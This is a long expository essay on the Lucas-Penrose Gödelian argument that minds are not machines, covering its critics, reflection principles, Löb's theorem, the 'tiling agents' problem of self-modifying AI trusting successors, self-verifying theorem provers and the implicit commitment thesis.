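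Chalmers added that mathematicians disagree about some axioms of set theory, so any universal algorithm they share for judging truth is a vague one, and "a fuzzy algorithm cannot be Gödelized". Penrose answered that his argument needs agreement only about Π1-sentences. Whether a computation halts is a definite question, even if some questions about very large infinite sets aren't. He agreed that a belief about large sets might occasionally affect whether a mathematician accepts a particular Π1-sentence, but he didn't think this mattered much.

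Penrose's longer answer concerns how an unknowable algorithm could come to exist. The previous argument from natural selection is one part of it, and the other concerns robots built to do mathematics. Penrose accepts that a robot's program might be almost unimaginably complicated after training. But the engineers would know the procedures that produced it, such as artificial neural networks, genetic algorithms and simulated environments. Penrose argues that these procedures would be enough to construct a formal system containing everything the robots could assert with complete confidence. The robots could also learn about this system and then apply Gödel's argument to it.

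This gets around the complexity of the final program but gives no reason to trust the program's conclusions. A developer can know every line of a training procedure without knowing whether the resulting network makes mistakes. McDermott (1995) says in *Penrose is Wrong* that if somebody showed him a program listing and claimed it embodied him, he would have no reason to believe that its conclusions were always correct. Penrose would reply that the robots already trust their own most confident conclusions, so they should trust a system that produces exactly those conclusions. His "new argument" develops this idea.

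### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Penrose did. In a 1951 lecture, which Cheng quotes, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems. Both could be true. A diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, and "absolutely unsolvable" means that no human proof could settle it, whatever axioms people came to accept.

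In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Peter Koellner takes the claim that the mind cannot be mechanized to mean that no idealised finite machine has the same mathematical output as an idealised human mind. "Idealised" here means ignoring limits such as tiredness and a short life.

The disjunction follows from Gödel's first theorem. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that an idealised human could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By the theorem, there is at least one true statement that the machine does not produce. No human can prove that statement, since the machine would then produce it, or disprove it, since it is true. So if the mind is such a machine, there are arithmetical problems it can never solve.

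Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he admitted he had no convincing argument for either belief. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who was cautious even about the disjunction because it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind *is* a finite machine.

Penrose found it far-fetched that an algorithm could be sound but impossible for people to recognise as sound. Such an algorithm would give rise to an absolutely unsolvable diophantine problem, and Penrose conceded that when he put it this way, the algorithm's existence did "not seem at all out of the question". This concession is important because nobody has shown that people could in principle solve every problem about whole numbers, and it would be surprising if they could.

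### Mistakes

McDermott thought Conclusion G was true but harmless, since no sensible person would think that mathematicians use a sound algorithm. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must have different colours, and nobody pointed out the error in print for 11 years. If mathematicians are fallible, Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a fallible program from being as good at mathematics as they are.

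McDermott also pointed out that a contradiction does less harm in a program than in a formal system, because a program needn't draw every conclusion that follows from the contradiction. He imagined a program that answers "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat", but answers every other statement P with "P and not-P". Its contradictions don't stop it from answering correctly about the earth's shape.

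Penrose replied that he was talking about what mathematicians can perceive in principle. Individuals make mistakes, but mathematicians can correct them by an impersonal standard, and given enough time they can usually tell whether an argument is right. Kempe's failed proof contained an important part of the correct proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found in 1976. Penrose thought that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be in doubt too.

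Chalmers chose not to rely on the objection that people make mistakes either. If overlooking those mistakes were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, no sound system could match people's ability to see that Gödel sentences are true, and people would have this ability only because their reasoning was unsound. He found that very implausible.

Penrose also asked how mathematicians could approach a non-computable ideal if they were only computers. A computer can do this if it is allowed to change its answers. Suppose a program has to say whether a given computation ever halts. It first answers "never", then runs the computation and changes its answer if the computation halts. Its final answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once. Turing proved that no program can answer correctly for every computation without ever changing an answer. So the ability to correct mistakes is not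 enough to show that mathematicians are doing something non-computational.

However, the program has no way to determine when its answer is final, while a mathematician who has a proof claims to know that the question is settled. Penrose calls conclusions of this kind "unassailable". McDermott asked what that means and concluded that it amounts to a subjective feeling. He ruled out publication in a good journal, and even survival for a hundred years, because some errors have lasted longer. He also ruled out provability in a particular formal system, because Penrose denies that any formal system contains everything unassailable.

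Penrose tried to show that computation could remove the errors from his robots' assertions. Each robot marks the conclusions it considers unassailable. Penrose supposed that errors among these are rare and partly random, so comparing a huge number of simulated robots should expose them. His argument needs only a finite number of assertions. He said that anyone who relies on errors to escape Gödel's argument would have to believe in a kind of "conspiracy" that stops every computational procedure from finding them all.

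McDermott restated part of this argument in his own terms and called it ingenious. He imagined giving the mathematical community 500 years to solve each problem up to a certain length and another 500 years to look for mistakes, and supposed that no mistake ever survived. He showed that any program this reliable must fail to answer some question about halting. But it doesn't follow that people could answer it. To construct the question, they would need a complete description of the program, which would have to simulate many mathematicians and much of their surroundings. To know the answer, they would also have to prove that the program was reliable, even if all its errors had been removed.

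### Simulating a mathematician

The philosopher John Searle (1995) objected in *The Mystery of Consciousness* that Penrose had misunderstood what a computer model of the mind is for. Searle had used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that the mind isn't a program, but he thought a computer could simulate a brain as it can simulate a hurricane or the Brazilian economy. A model of a mathematician's brain reproduces what happens in the brain, mistakes included. It needn't be a method for finding mathematical truths, just as a model of an economy needn't be a method for making money. Even if no theorem-proving algorithm could establish everything that mathematicians know, it wouldn't follow that no program could simulate what happens in their brains when they come to know it.

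Searle's distinction is correct, but it doesn't by itself answer Penrose. A simulated mathematician would state theorems, and another program could collect them, so the collection would be the output of an algorithm even if nobody had designed the simulation to judge truth. If all the theorems were true, Gödel's argument would produce a true Π1-sentence that wasn't among them. Penrose's robots already include such simulations, because he allows any computation inside them and considers only what they assert.

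Searle therefore needs to say either that the collection contains mistakes or that nobody could know that it doesn't. He says something like the latter earlier in the review, where he argues that a program might be so long that nobody could grasp all of it, even if they could understand each step. Searle reports that Putnam had made the same objection in a newspaper review of *Shadows of the Mind*, and that Penrose replied with an indignant letter.

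### The new argument

Penrose complained that almost none of his nine critics had addressed the central argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. The argument is meant to work for a formal system F even if F is far too complicated for anyone to check. Let "I am F" be short for "F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". A mathematician who comes across F could then reason as follows.

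1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. I am supposing that this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. Then G(F′) is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. But I have just worked out G(F′) by supposing that I am F. F′ has all my methods of proof and the same supposition, so it should be able to prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

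The mathematician doesn't examine any of F's rules. They trust F only because they trust themselves and are supposing that they are F. Chalmers, the only one of the nine to discuss this argument in detail, thought it avoided the obvious flaws in earlier versions. In Chalmers's version, the mathematician supposes that they *know* they are F. Penrose said they need only suppose that they are F. If Penrose is right, even a complete science of the brain couldn't correctly identify F as the system behind human mathematics.

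Chalmers eventually decided the mistake was in step 2. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that believing in your own consistency can lead to a contradiction even if you don't assume that you are F.

Suppose someone knows basic arithmetic and can apply modus ponens. Whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it. They know these facts about themselves, and they are certain that they don't believe any contradictions. Gödel's method gives a sentence S that is true exactly when this person doesn't believe S. If they believed S, they would believe both that they don't believe it, because S is equivalent to that, and that they do, which is a contradiction. The person can work this out, and since they are certain that they believe no contradictions, they conclude that they don't believe S.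 But S follows from that conclusion, so they now believe S and have contradicted themselves.

This reasoning never assumes that the person is a computer, so Chalmers concluded that Penrose had traced the contradiction to the wrong assumption. Chalmers argued that we may well be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

Penrose thought this was far too drastic, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. He said the contradiction arises only if there is no limit on what the reasoner may assert. To show this, he imagined a reasoner that asserts all the true Π1-sentences and nothing else. It can privately reflect, without contradiction, that everything it asserts is true. The sentence "This reasoner doesn't assert S" means that S isn't a true Π1-sentence. This claim isn't itself a Π1-sentence, so the reasoner never has to decide whether to assert it.

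But Penrose's imaginary reasoner isn't a computer. For a computational system F, "F doesn't prove S" means that a search through F's proofs never finds a proof of S, which is a Π1-sentence. So the restriction to Π1-sentences doesn't help F assert its own consistency. Penrose thinks this supports his case, because if mathematicians can trust themselves about Π1-sentences and computers can't, then mathematicians aren't computers. His opponents can answer that people don't have the kind of certainty about themselves that this requires.

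The restriction also causes a problem for step 3 of the new argument. "If I am F, then G(F′) is true" isn't a Π1-sentence, because "I am F" isn't a claim that some computation never halts. The soundness of F′ depends on whether F is right about statements like this one. So mathematicians who trust only their Π1 conclusions have no reason to accept the step.

Logicians have since tried to state the argument precisely. Cheng lists studies by Per Lindström and Stewart Shapiro, among others. One difficulty is that the argument involves the truth of statements that may themselves be about truth or about what people can prove. Without restrictions on such statements, paradoxes like "This sentence is false" arise. With the usual restrictions, either Penrose's reasoning no longer works or it needs assumptions that his opponents can reject. According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel hoped that solving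 such paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind isn't a machine.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a theory in which "true" can apply to statements that contain the word "true", and added principles about what an idealised human could prove by any means. Cheng reports that the theory is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but that Penrose's argument fails in it. For statements of arithmetic, the theory can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine, or the claim that there are absolutely unsolvable problems. Koellner suspected that both claims are absolutely undecidable.

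Logicians disagree about which of the several theories of truth of this kind is best, so the argument's failure in one doesn't settle the matter. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reaches the more general result that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. The paper also describes a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

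### A machine that knows it is a machine

The clearest results come from a simpler theory that the logician William Reinhardt studied in the 1980s. It describes an idealised mind that knows basic logic and arithmetic and draws every conclusion that follows. Everything it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The mind also knows these principles about itself, including that everything it knows is true. Reinhardt asked which claims about such a mind being a machine are consistent with these principles.

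| Claim | Compatible with the theory? | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mind knows | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| The mind knows, of one particular machine, that it does this | No | Reinhardt |

Reinhardt conjectured the result in the middle row, and Carlson proved it in 2000 using infinite ordinals. As Alexander (2013) summarizes it in *Fast-collapsing theories*, a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. For example, it might know that it is one of the machines on the list, but there is no number n for which it knows that it is machine n.

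*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof that a machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. A machine that knows it is machine n can replace "I know X" with "machine n outputs X", which is a statement of arithmetic. It can then construct a sentence that is true exactly when machine n doesn't output it. The machine reasons that the sentence would be false if it output it, and it knows that it outputs only truths, so it concludes that it won't output the sentence. But this proves the sentence, so the machine does output it, which is a contradiction. A machine that doesn't know its own number can't make the replacement.

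The theory also avoids the contradiction that Chalmers found, because it can't express "I don't know this sentence". Cheng notes that a theory in which the mind can talk about its knowledge more freely may be inconsistent. Carlson's result shows that these principles about knowledge don't rule out a mind knowing that it is a machine, even if we add that the mind knows it is truthful. But because a person can say things like "I don't know this sentence", the result doesn't show that a person could know that they were a machine.

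Carlson's machine knows that it never goes wrong, but it doesn't understand why. It can't identify the program it follows, so it can't go through the program's rules and see that each one preserves truth. Someone who understands Peano arithmetic can see that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. If some program produces everything that people can prove, they may be able to do the same for many parts of their reasoning but not for the whole program.

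### Where opinion stands

Cheng reports that most philosophers and logicians don't find Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fully convincing, though they agree less about what is wrong with them. There is a consensus that Gödel's argument for his disjunction works, but no compelling evidence for either disjunct. Feferman, one of the critics, agreed with Penrose that understanding is essential to mathematics. He was also convinced that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but said the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

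Recent work still discusses the argument but treats it as doubtful. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies it among the objections to digital consciousness that say consciousness goes beyond what any Turing machine can do. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) calls it "quite contested" and gives as a core objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that some critics question whether the argument would support Penrose's claims about consciousness and physics even if it succeeded.

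*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and argues that formal systems don't have the limitation Penrose relies on. It accepts that Peano arithmetic can't prove the usual consistency statement, but argues that this statement is stronger than consistency requires, and that Peano arithmetic can instead verify a method that takes any derivation and proves that it doesn't end in a contradiction. Even if this is right, Penrose can reply that Peano arithmetic would be handling each derivation separately, much as it can prove Goodstein's theorem for each starting number. Someone who trusts its proofs can conclude that no derivation ends in a contradiction, which Peano arithmetic still can't prove.

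## Machines that reason about the soundness of their own rules

Chalmers suggested building a machine to assume that its mathematical system is consistent. Logicians know better ways to extend a machine beyond its original rules, and in some of them the machine proves that those rules are sound instead of assuming it.

### Reflection principles

Let φ stand for any sentence in the language of a formal system F. The *local reflection principle* for F consists of every sentence of this form:

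if F proves φ, then φ

In logical notation this is Prov_F(⌜φ⌝) → φ, where ⌜φ⌝ is a number that encodes the sentence φ. There is one such sentence for each φ. Let F′ be F with all of these sentences as extra axioms. A program can write them out, since it only has to copy each φ into a template. F′ proves G(F), the statement that F is consistent, in three steps:

1. Taking φ to be 0 = 1, F′ has the axiom "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
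2. F proves that 0 = 1 is false, so F′ does too.
3. Therefore F′ proves that F doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is G(F).

F′ is a formal system with its own Gödel sentence, G(F′). Adding the reflection principle for F′ gives F″, which proves G(F′), and so on. Penrose said that people have a never-ending ability to stand back from the rules they were using. Adding a reflection principle is one way of standing back, and a short program can repeat it for as long as it runs.

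The *uniform reflection principle* is stronger, and covers properties of numbers as well as single sentences. Under this principle, for every number n, if F proves that n has a given property, then n has it. Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem for each starting number but not for all of them at once. It also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number, so a program that adds uniform reflection as an axiom can conclude that all Goodstein sequences reach 0.

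A program with these axioms still has no reason to think that F is sound. Someone who understands Peano arithmetic does have a reason to think it is sound, namely that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Peano arithmetic can't express this argument because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

Logicians avoid this problem by adding the word "true" to the language, along with a few axioms about it. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true, and "not A" is true exactly when A isn't. They also allow induction on statements that contain the new word. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, points out that the resulting system can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The proof is the same induction a person would give.

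A program that searched through the proofs of this larger system would eventually find the reason Peano arithmetic is sound, not just the fact that it is. A sceptic can therefore no longer say that no formal system can contain the argument for soundness, but can still object that the program would be like the pupil who checks each line about remainders without knowing which lines matter.

The axioms about truth are a substantial addition. *Reflecting on believability* discusses a much weaker theory, whose only axioms about truth are sentences such as "'4,572 is even' is true exactly when 4,572 is even". That theory can't prove the general law about "A and B" on its own, but it can once uniform reflection is added.

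### Repeating the step past infinity

In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens when a system keeps taking this step. Adding to a system F₀ the statement that F₀ is consistent gives F₁, and repeating the step gives F₂, F₃ and so on. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each system is strictly stronger than the one before, provided that F₀ never wrongly proves that a computation halts.

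Combining the axioms of all these systems extends the sequence to a system called F_ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. F_ω is also a formal system, because a program can list its axioms, and it has its own consistency statement. Adding that statement as an axiom gives F_(ω+1), and the process continues through larger ordinals. Turing called the result an ordinal logic.

To carry this out, a program needs a computable description of the ordinal, and two descriptions of the same ordinal can lead to different systems. Turing proved that for every true Π1-sentence, there is a description of ω + 1 that leads from Peano arithmetic to a system that proves the sentence (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). It sounds as if a machine could discover every truth of this kind just by reflecting on its own rules.

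A simplified version of the trick shows why it can't. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. Let P be a program that looks for a counterexample and halts if it finds one. Define a system by a procedure that lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic one at a time, runs P for one more step after each, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if P ever halts.

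If Goldbach's conjecture is true, P never halts, and this is a correct description of Peano arithmetic. Adding the statement "the system with this description is consistent" then gives a proof of the conjecture, because if P halted, 0 = 1 would be an axiom. But a mathematician would learn nothing from this proof. Trust in Peano arithmetic gives them a reason to accept the new statement only if they know that the description is correct, and to know that, they must already know that P never halts. Turing hid a similar condition in the description of the ordinal instead of the list of axioms.

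Turing hoped to reach more complicated truths in the same way. In 1962 Feferman proved that neither repeating consistency statements nor repeating local reflection is enough to prove all truths of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". Repeating uniform reflection is enough for every truth of arithmetic, a result known as Feferman's completeness theorem. Its original proof uses increasingly entangled versions of Turing's trick. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs and work out exactly how far the process has to go. If any computable ordering is allowed, ω + 1 steps are enough to prove every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", while some truths of the simpler form "for every x there is a y …" can't be reached in ω steps or fewer.

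No program can list only correct descriptions and still list enough of them to prove every true Π1-sentence. If one could, running all the resulting systems side by side would print every true Π1-sentence and no false ones. We could then find out whether any computation halts by running it while waiting for the sentence that it never halts to be printed. Either the computation would halt or the sentence would appear, but Turing had proved that no program can decide whether every computation halts.

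Feferman also found paths through the standard system of ordinal descriptions along which repeated uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), these paths are so complicated that even definitions far beyond the reach of computation can't specify one, and Feferman stressed that this limits what we can conclude about knowledge from the theorem. In his review of Penrose, Feferman agreed that no algorithm laid down in advance can carry out the process for all computable ordinals.

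This would support Penrose's wider conclusion if people could choose the right descriptions where programs can't, but nobody has shown that they can. In the Goldbach example, a mathematician is as stuck as a machine. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) imagines two people arguing about this point. One says that the ordinals a robot can use must have an upper bound, which a human could find by inspecting the robot's program. The other replies that somebody has to prove that each description gives an ordinal, and asks which axioms they may use. McCarthy finds it implausible that the powers of human thought depend much on such questions.

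### Löb's theorem

A system that reflects in this way is always one step behind itself. F′ has axioms about the soundness of F, but none about the soundness of F′. It would be simpler to have one system that proves its own reflection principle, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out:

If F proves "if F proves φ, then φ", then F proves φ.

The theorem applies to any F that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, and it follows from that theorem in a few steps.

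1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves φ, then φ".
2. Let H be F with "not φ" as an extra axiom. H proves that φ is false, so by step 1 it also proves that F doesn't prove φ.
3. If H were inconsistent, "not φ" would lead to a contradiction in F, and F would therefore prove φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out in H. Since H proves that F doesn't prove φ, H proves that H is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So H is inconsistent, and F proves φ.

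A consistent system can therefore prove its own reflection principle only for sentences that it already proves. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves that 4,572 is odd, then 4,572 is odd". Most people who accept Peano arithmetic would find this conditional too obvious to need a proof.

Halbach gives a shorter argument that no consistent system proves every instance of its own reflection principle. The argument uses a sentence that is true exactly when the system doesn't prove it, and closely resembles Chalmers's argument about people who are certain of their own consistency. This limit depends on the system having a description of itself, which is why Carlson's machine could know that it was truthful without knowing its own code.

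### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes a practical problem for an AI deciding whether to build another AI or rewrite itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds a successor with the same goals and way of reasoning, which builds another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor.

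Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if F proves that opening it is safe. The agent considers handing the plant over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance which valves the successor will open, because the successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't found. But the agent can prove that whenever the successor opens a valve, F proves that opening it is safe.

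To approve the successor, the agent needs to conclude that opening those valves is safe. That requires "if F proves that opening this valve is safe, then opening it is safe", for valves it knows nothing else about. By Löb's theorem, a consistent F proves this only for the valves that it already proves safe. So the agent can't approve a successor that follows the same rule as the agent, or approve leaving itself in charge tomorrow. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

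The agent could reason in F′ and build a successor that reasons in F, since F′ contains the reflection principle for F. But the successor would be weaker than the agent, and would have to build a still weaker one. An agent that starts with ten levels of reflection has none left after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several ways around this problem, each with drawbacks.

A human manager would hand the plant over to a faster colleague with the same training without first proving that her own judgement was sound. She only needs to think it is reliable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take a similar approach to artificial agents in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would tile. They sketch tiling results for agents that choose whatever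 has the highest expected value. This approach lets an agent trust a successor without proof, and so without the unassailable certainty that Penrose attributes to mathematicians.

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that the obstacle needs to be overcome. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, asked whether it would be enough to keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful. Such a system never has to approve a replacement for its own top level, but this doesn't help if the system can also rewrite the algorithm.

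### Provers that check themselves

Programmers have built theorem provers that reason about their own rules. These provers avoid the limit set by Löb's theorem by proving a weaker claim than "everything this system proves is true".

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore built an early example, which they described in *Metafunctions* (1981). Their theorem prover worked in a logic based on the programming language Lisp. A user could write a new procedure for simplifying formulas, such as one that cancels terms on both sides of an equation, and have the prover try to prove that the procedure never changes a formula's value. If the proof succeeded, the prover would then use the procedure directly, without going through the basic steps each time.

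The prover thus established that a new rule preserves truth before using it. But it proved this only about the new procedure, using the old rules. Boyer and Moore gave an ordinary argument on paper that the whole arrangement was safe, and users also had to trust that the prover's own code and the Lisp system that ran it were correct. The new procedure made the prover faster but didn't let it prove anything that the old rules couldn't, since each use of the procedure could in principle be replaced by a longer proof using the basic steps.

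Jared Davis took the idea further with Milawa, a prover that starts with a small proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, it must prove that the new one accepts only formulas provable by the original checker's rules. This proof doesn't establish that either checker accepts only truths. After the switch, Milawa can accept a formula by showing that a proof exists, without constructing that proof.

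In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), Davis and Magnus Myreen then used HOL4, a different prover with a stronger logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its core follow that logic, and that the machine code of the Lisp system underneath runs those lines correctly. So any theorem Milawa prints is true, assuming that HOL4 itself is sound, that their mathematical model of the processor is accurate, and that the hardware and operating system work properly.

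John Harrison's *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) shows how close a prover can get to proving its own consistency. HOL Light has an axiom that there are infinitely many objects. Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its logic without that axiom is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add a new axiom that provides a larger infinite collection. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires some such difference between the system used for the proof and the system proved consistent.

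Provers that mathematicians use today have the same limit. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used the prover Coq to verify a checker for Coq's own core language. They proved that the checker accepts only what Coq's official rules allow, but they assumed that every computation written in the core language finishes. That assumption implies that Coq is consistent, so Coq can't prove it unless Coq is inconsistent. The verification therefore protects users against programming errors in the checker but not against a mistake in the rules.

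Mario Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean, another widely used prover, in Lean itself and described it in *Lean4Lean* (2024). The checker successfully checked Lean's main mathematical library, and Carneiro reported the first steps towards proving that it follows Lean's rules. He had earlier argued on paper that the rules themselves are sound, assuming set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

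All these projects rely on something unverified, such as a stronger logic, an extra axiom or the hardware. Human mathematicians do something similar when they argue that Peano arithmetic is sound, because they use ideas about truth that Peano arithmetic doesn't contain. Whether such a chain of support has to end somewhere is a separate question about reasons in general.

### McCarthy's proposal

The provers examine rules, but they keep no record of how they came to use those rules or what else they believe. McCarthy proposed a program that would keep such a record. He said he substantially agreed with how Penrose characterised awareness and understanding, and disagreed only about whether computers could have them.

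McCarthy's program stores everything it knows as sentences of logic. It can reason only with the sentences in one part of its memory, its "consciousness". Some sentences enter this part automatically, such as a report that somebody has come into the room. The program adds others by observing itself. It keeps a journal of its past beliefs and actions, and records how it reached its current beliefs, so that it can answer questions such as "Why don't I believe P?" It can also treat its whole state of mind up to the present as a single object and reason about it.

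Gödel's theorem affects even simple cases of this kind of reasoning. Suppose a program has to determine whether it knows somebody's telephone number. If it does, it can find or deduce the number. But to conclude that it doesn't, it has to show that no number follows from its beliefs. Every number would follow from inconsistent beliefs, so showing this would also show that its beliefs are consistent, which the program can't prove from those beliefs. McCarthy's solution was to have the program prove only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them.

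McCarthy also thought Penrose had underestimated machines by implicitly denying them two kinds of reasoning that Penrose himself used. One is reasoning about theories in general, which McCarthy said was no different in principle from reasoning about any other objects. The other is reasoning to conclusions that new information might overturn, as when someone prefers the simplest explanation. McCarthy thought mathematicians had come to accept some axioms of set theory in this way.

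Penrose replied that it's easy to suggest computational definitions of "awareness", "understanding" and "beliefs", but these definitions may not capture the qualities people have. He didn't accept that McCarthy's systems would be conscious "in the sense that one could actually *be* such a system". His reason was the Gödelian argument, which he believed had already shown that computation can't produce understanding.

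In McCarthy's program, a sentence is in "consciousness" if it is available for reasoning and for controlling action, which is close to Block's definition of access-consciousness. Penrose's remark about *being* such a system concerns what Block calls phenomenal consciousness, which McCarthy's definition doesn't establish. Penrose also denied that the program would understand anything, but he based this on the Gödelian argument, so someone who rejects that argument has no new reason here to agree with him. McCarthy described a design, not a working program.

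### Does accepting a system commit you to its soundness?

Penrose's case depends on the idea that anyone who relies on F should also accept that F is sound. Philosophers call a general version of this the *implicit commitment thesis*. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, quotes the philosopher Walter Dean's formulation that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is committed to various further statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The usual examples are consistency statements and reflection principles. The commitment is implicit because these statements don't follow logically from the axioms.

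Brauer defends the thesis using a notion of mathematical certainty, which means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Brauer's main premise is that if some axioms prove φ, any grounds for doubting φ are also grounds for doubting the axioms. Suppose someone is certain of F's axioms but has grounds to doubt "if F proves φ, then φ". Then there must be a plausible scenario in which F proves φ but φ is false. At least one axiom must be false in that scenario, but the person has no grounds for thinking that any axiom could be false. So they have no grounds to doubt "if F proves φ, then φ" after all.

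The argument applies only if the person has a description of F's axioms and can recognise that these are the axioms they accept. It therefore doesn't apply to the Goldbach example, because a mathematician who accepts Peano arithmetic can't tell whether the tricky description describes Peano arithmetic. Brauer also considers the objection that talk of what "holds" in a scenario brings in the notion of truth, and replies that one can restate the argument purely in terms of certainty and doubt.

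Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive commitment to uniform reflection from two assumptions that look much weaker:

- If there is an efficient method for turning any proof in one system into a proof in another, and a very weak theory can show that it works, then the second system carries all the commitments of the first.
- If a very weak theory can show that every instance of a general statement is an axiom of a system, then accepting the system commits you to the general statement.

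Neither assumption is strong by itself, but together they commit anyone who accepts F to uniform reflection. To see why, choose any property φ. For every pair of numbers p and n, add to F the axiom "if p encodes a proof in F that n has φ, then n has φ". F already proves each of these axioms. If p does encode such a proof, F proves that n has φ. If it doesn't, F proves that it doesn't. Either way, the axiom follows. So by the first assumption, accepting the expanded list commits you to nothing beyond what accepting F did. But the list now contains every instance of the general statement that any number F proves to have φ does have φ. By the second assumption, you are therefore committed to the general statement, which is uniform reflection for φ.

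A critic could question the first assumption, because the construction works by changing how a system is presented, and Brauer and Halbach both think presentation matters. Łełyk and Nicolai have a good reply. A very weak theory can verify the change, so a person who accepts F can verify it too. Nobody can verify the change in the Goldbach example.

Dean's own objection was that some philosophies of mathematics justify a particular theory and nothing stronger. William Tait's finitism allows only a restricted kind of reasoning about finite objects, and Daniel Isaacson argued that Peano arithmetic has a privileged place as a natural stopping point. If either is right, a person can accept the theory without being committed to its soundness. Colclough (2024) also finds the thesis incompatible with the view that it can be rational to accept a theory and nothing beyond its logical consequences.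 Brauer answers that the thesis doesn't apply to finitists, because they have no description of the finitist theory as a whole that they can recognise and accept. He concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the thesis in its most general form, and defends a slightly weaker version.

Halbach discusses a different worry, that accepting a consistent system might commit someone to a contradiction, as with Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Restricting the thesis to sound systems would avoid the problem, but Halbach objects that people must be able to tell whether the restriction applies. In this example the contradiction seems to support the thesis, since it exposes a false axiom that a consistency check would have missed. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) uses much the same test for theories of truth, and counts one as trustworthy only if it is consistent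 with its own reflection principles.

Even if the thesis is right, being committed to F's soundness is different from knowing why F is sound. The philosopher Leon Horsten has argued that someone who accepts a theory can be entitled to believe a reflection principle without justifying it, because what they are already doing presupposes it. Halbach thinks this is too easy, since people have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. He says he wouldn't accept Horsten's argument in a logic exam in place of a proof by induction that the rules are sound.

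## The view that grasping requires conscious experience

Penrose thinks that someone who sees why a system's rules never fail must be conscious of what they are thinking about. Some philosophers hold similar views about grasp, for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

### From understanding to awareness

In his 2012 foreword, Penrose argues that mathematical understanding isn't an algorithm and that genuine understanding requires awareness. He thinks it would be "a misuse of the word" to say that something understands a matter of which it has no awareness. Since understanding certainly affects what people do, he infers that consciousness does too, and so isn't an epiphenomenon (something that accompanies mental processes without influencing them).

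This combines a claim about the word "understanding" with a claim about causes, and the first doesn't establish the second. A banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, but a perfect forgery would buy groceries just as well, so the note's origin doesn't affect what it can buy. In the same way, a state might count as understanding only if the person is aware, while its other features alone enable the person to find proofs.

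Penrose has a separate reason to think consciousness has effects. He argues from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians do something no computation could do, and he proposes that the same physical process produces both this ability and consciousness. But even if the argument worked, it would show only that something non-computable happens in the brain, and experience might still play no part in it.

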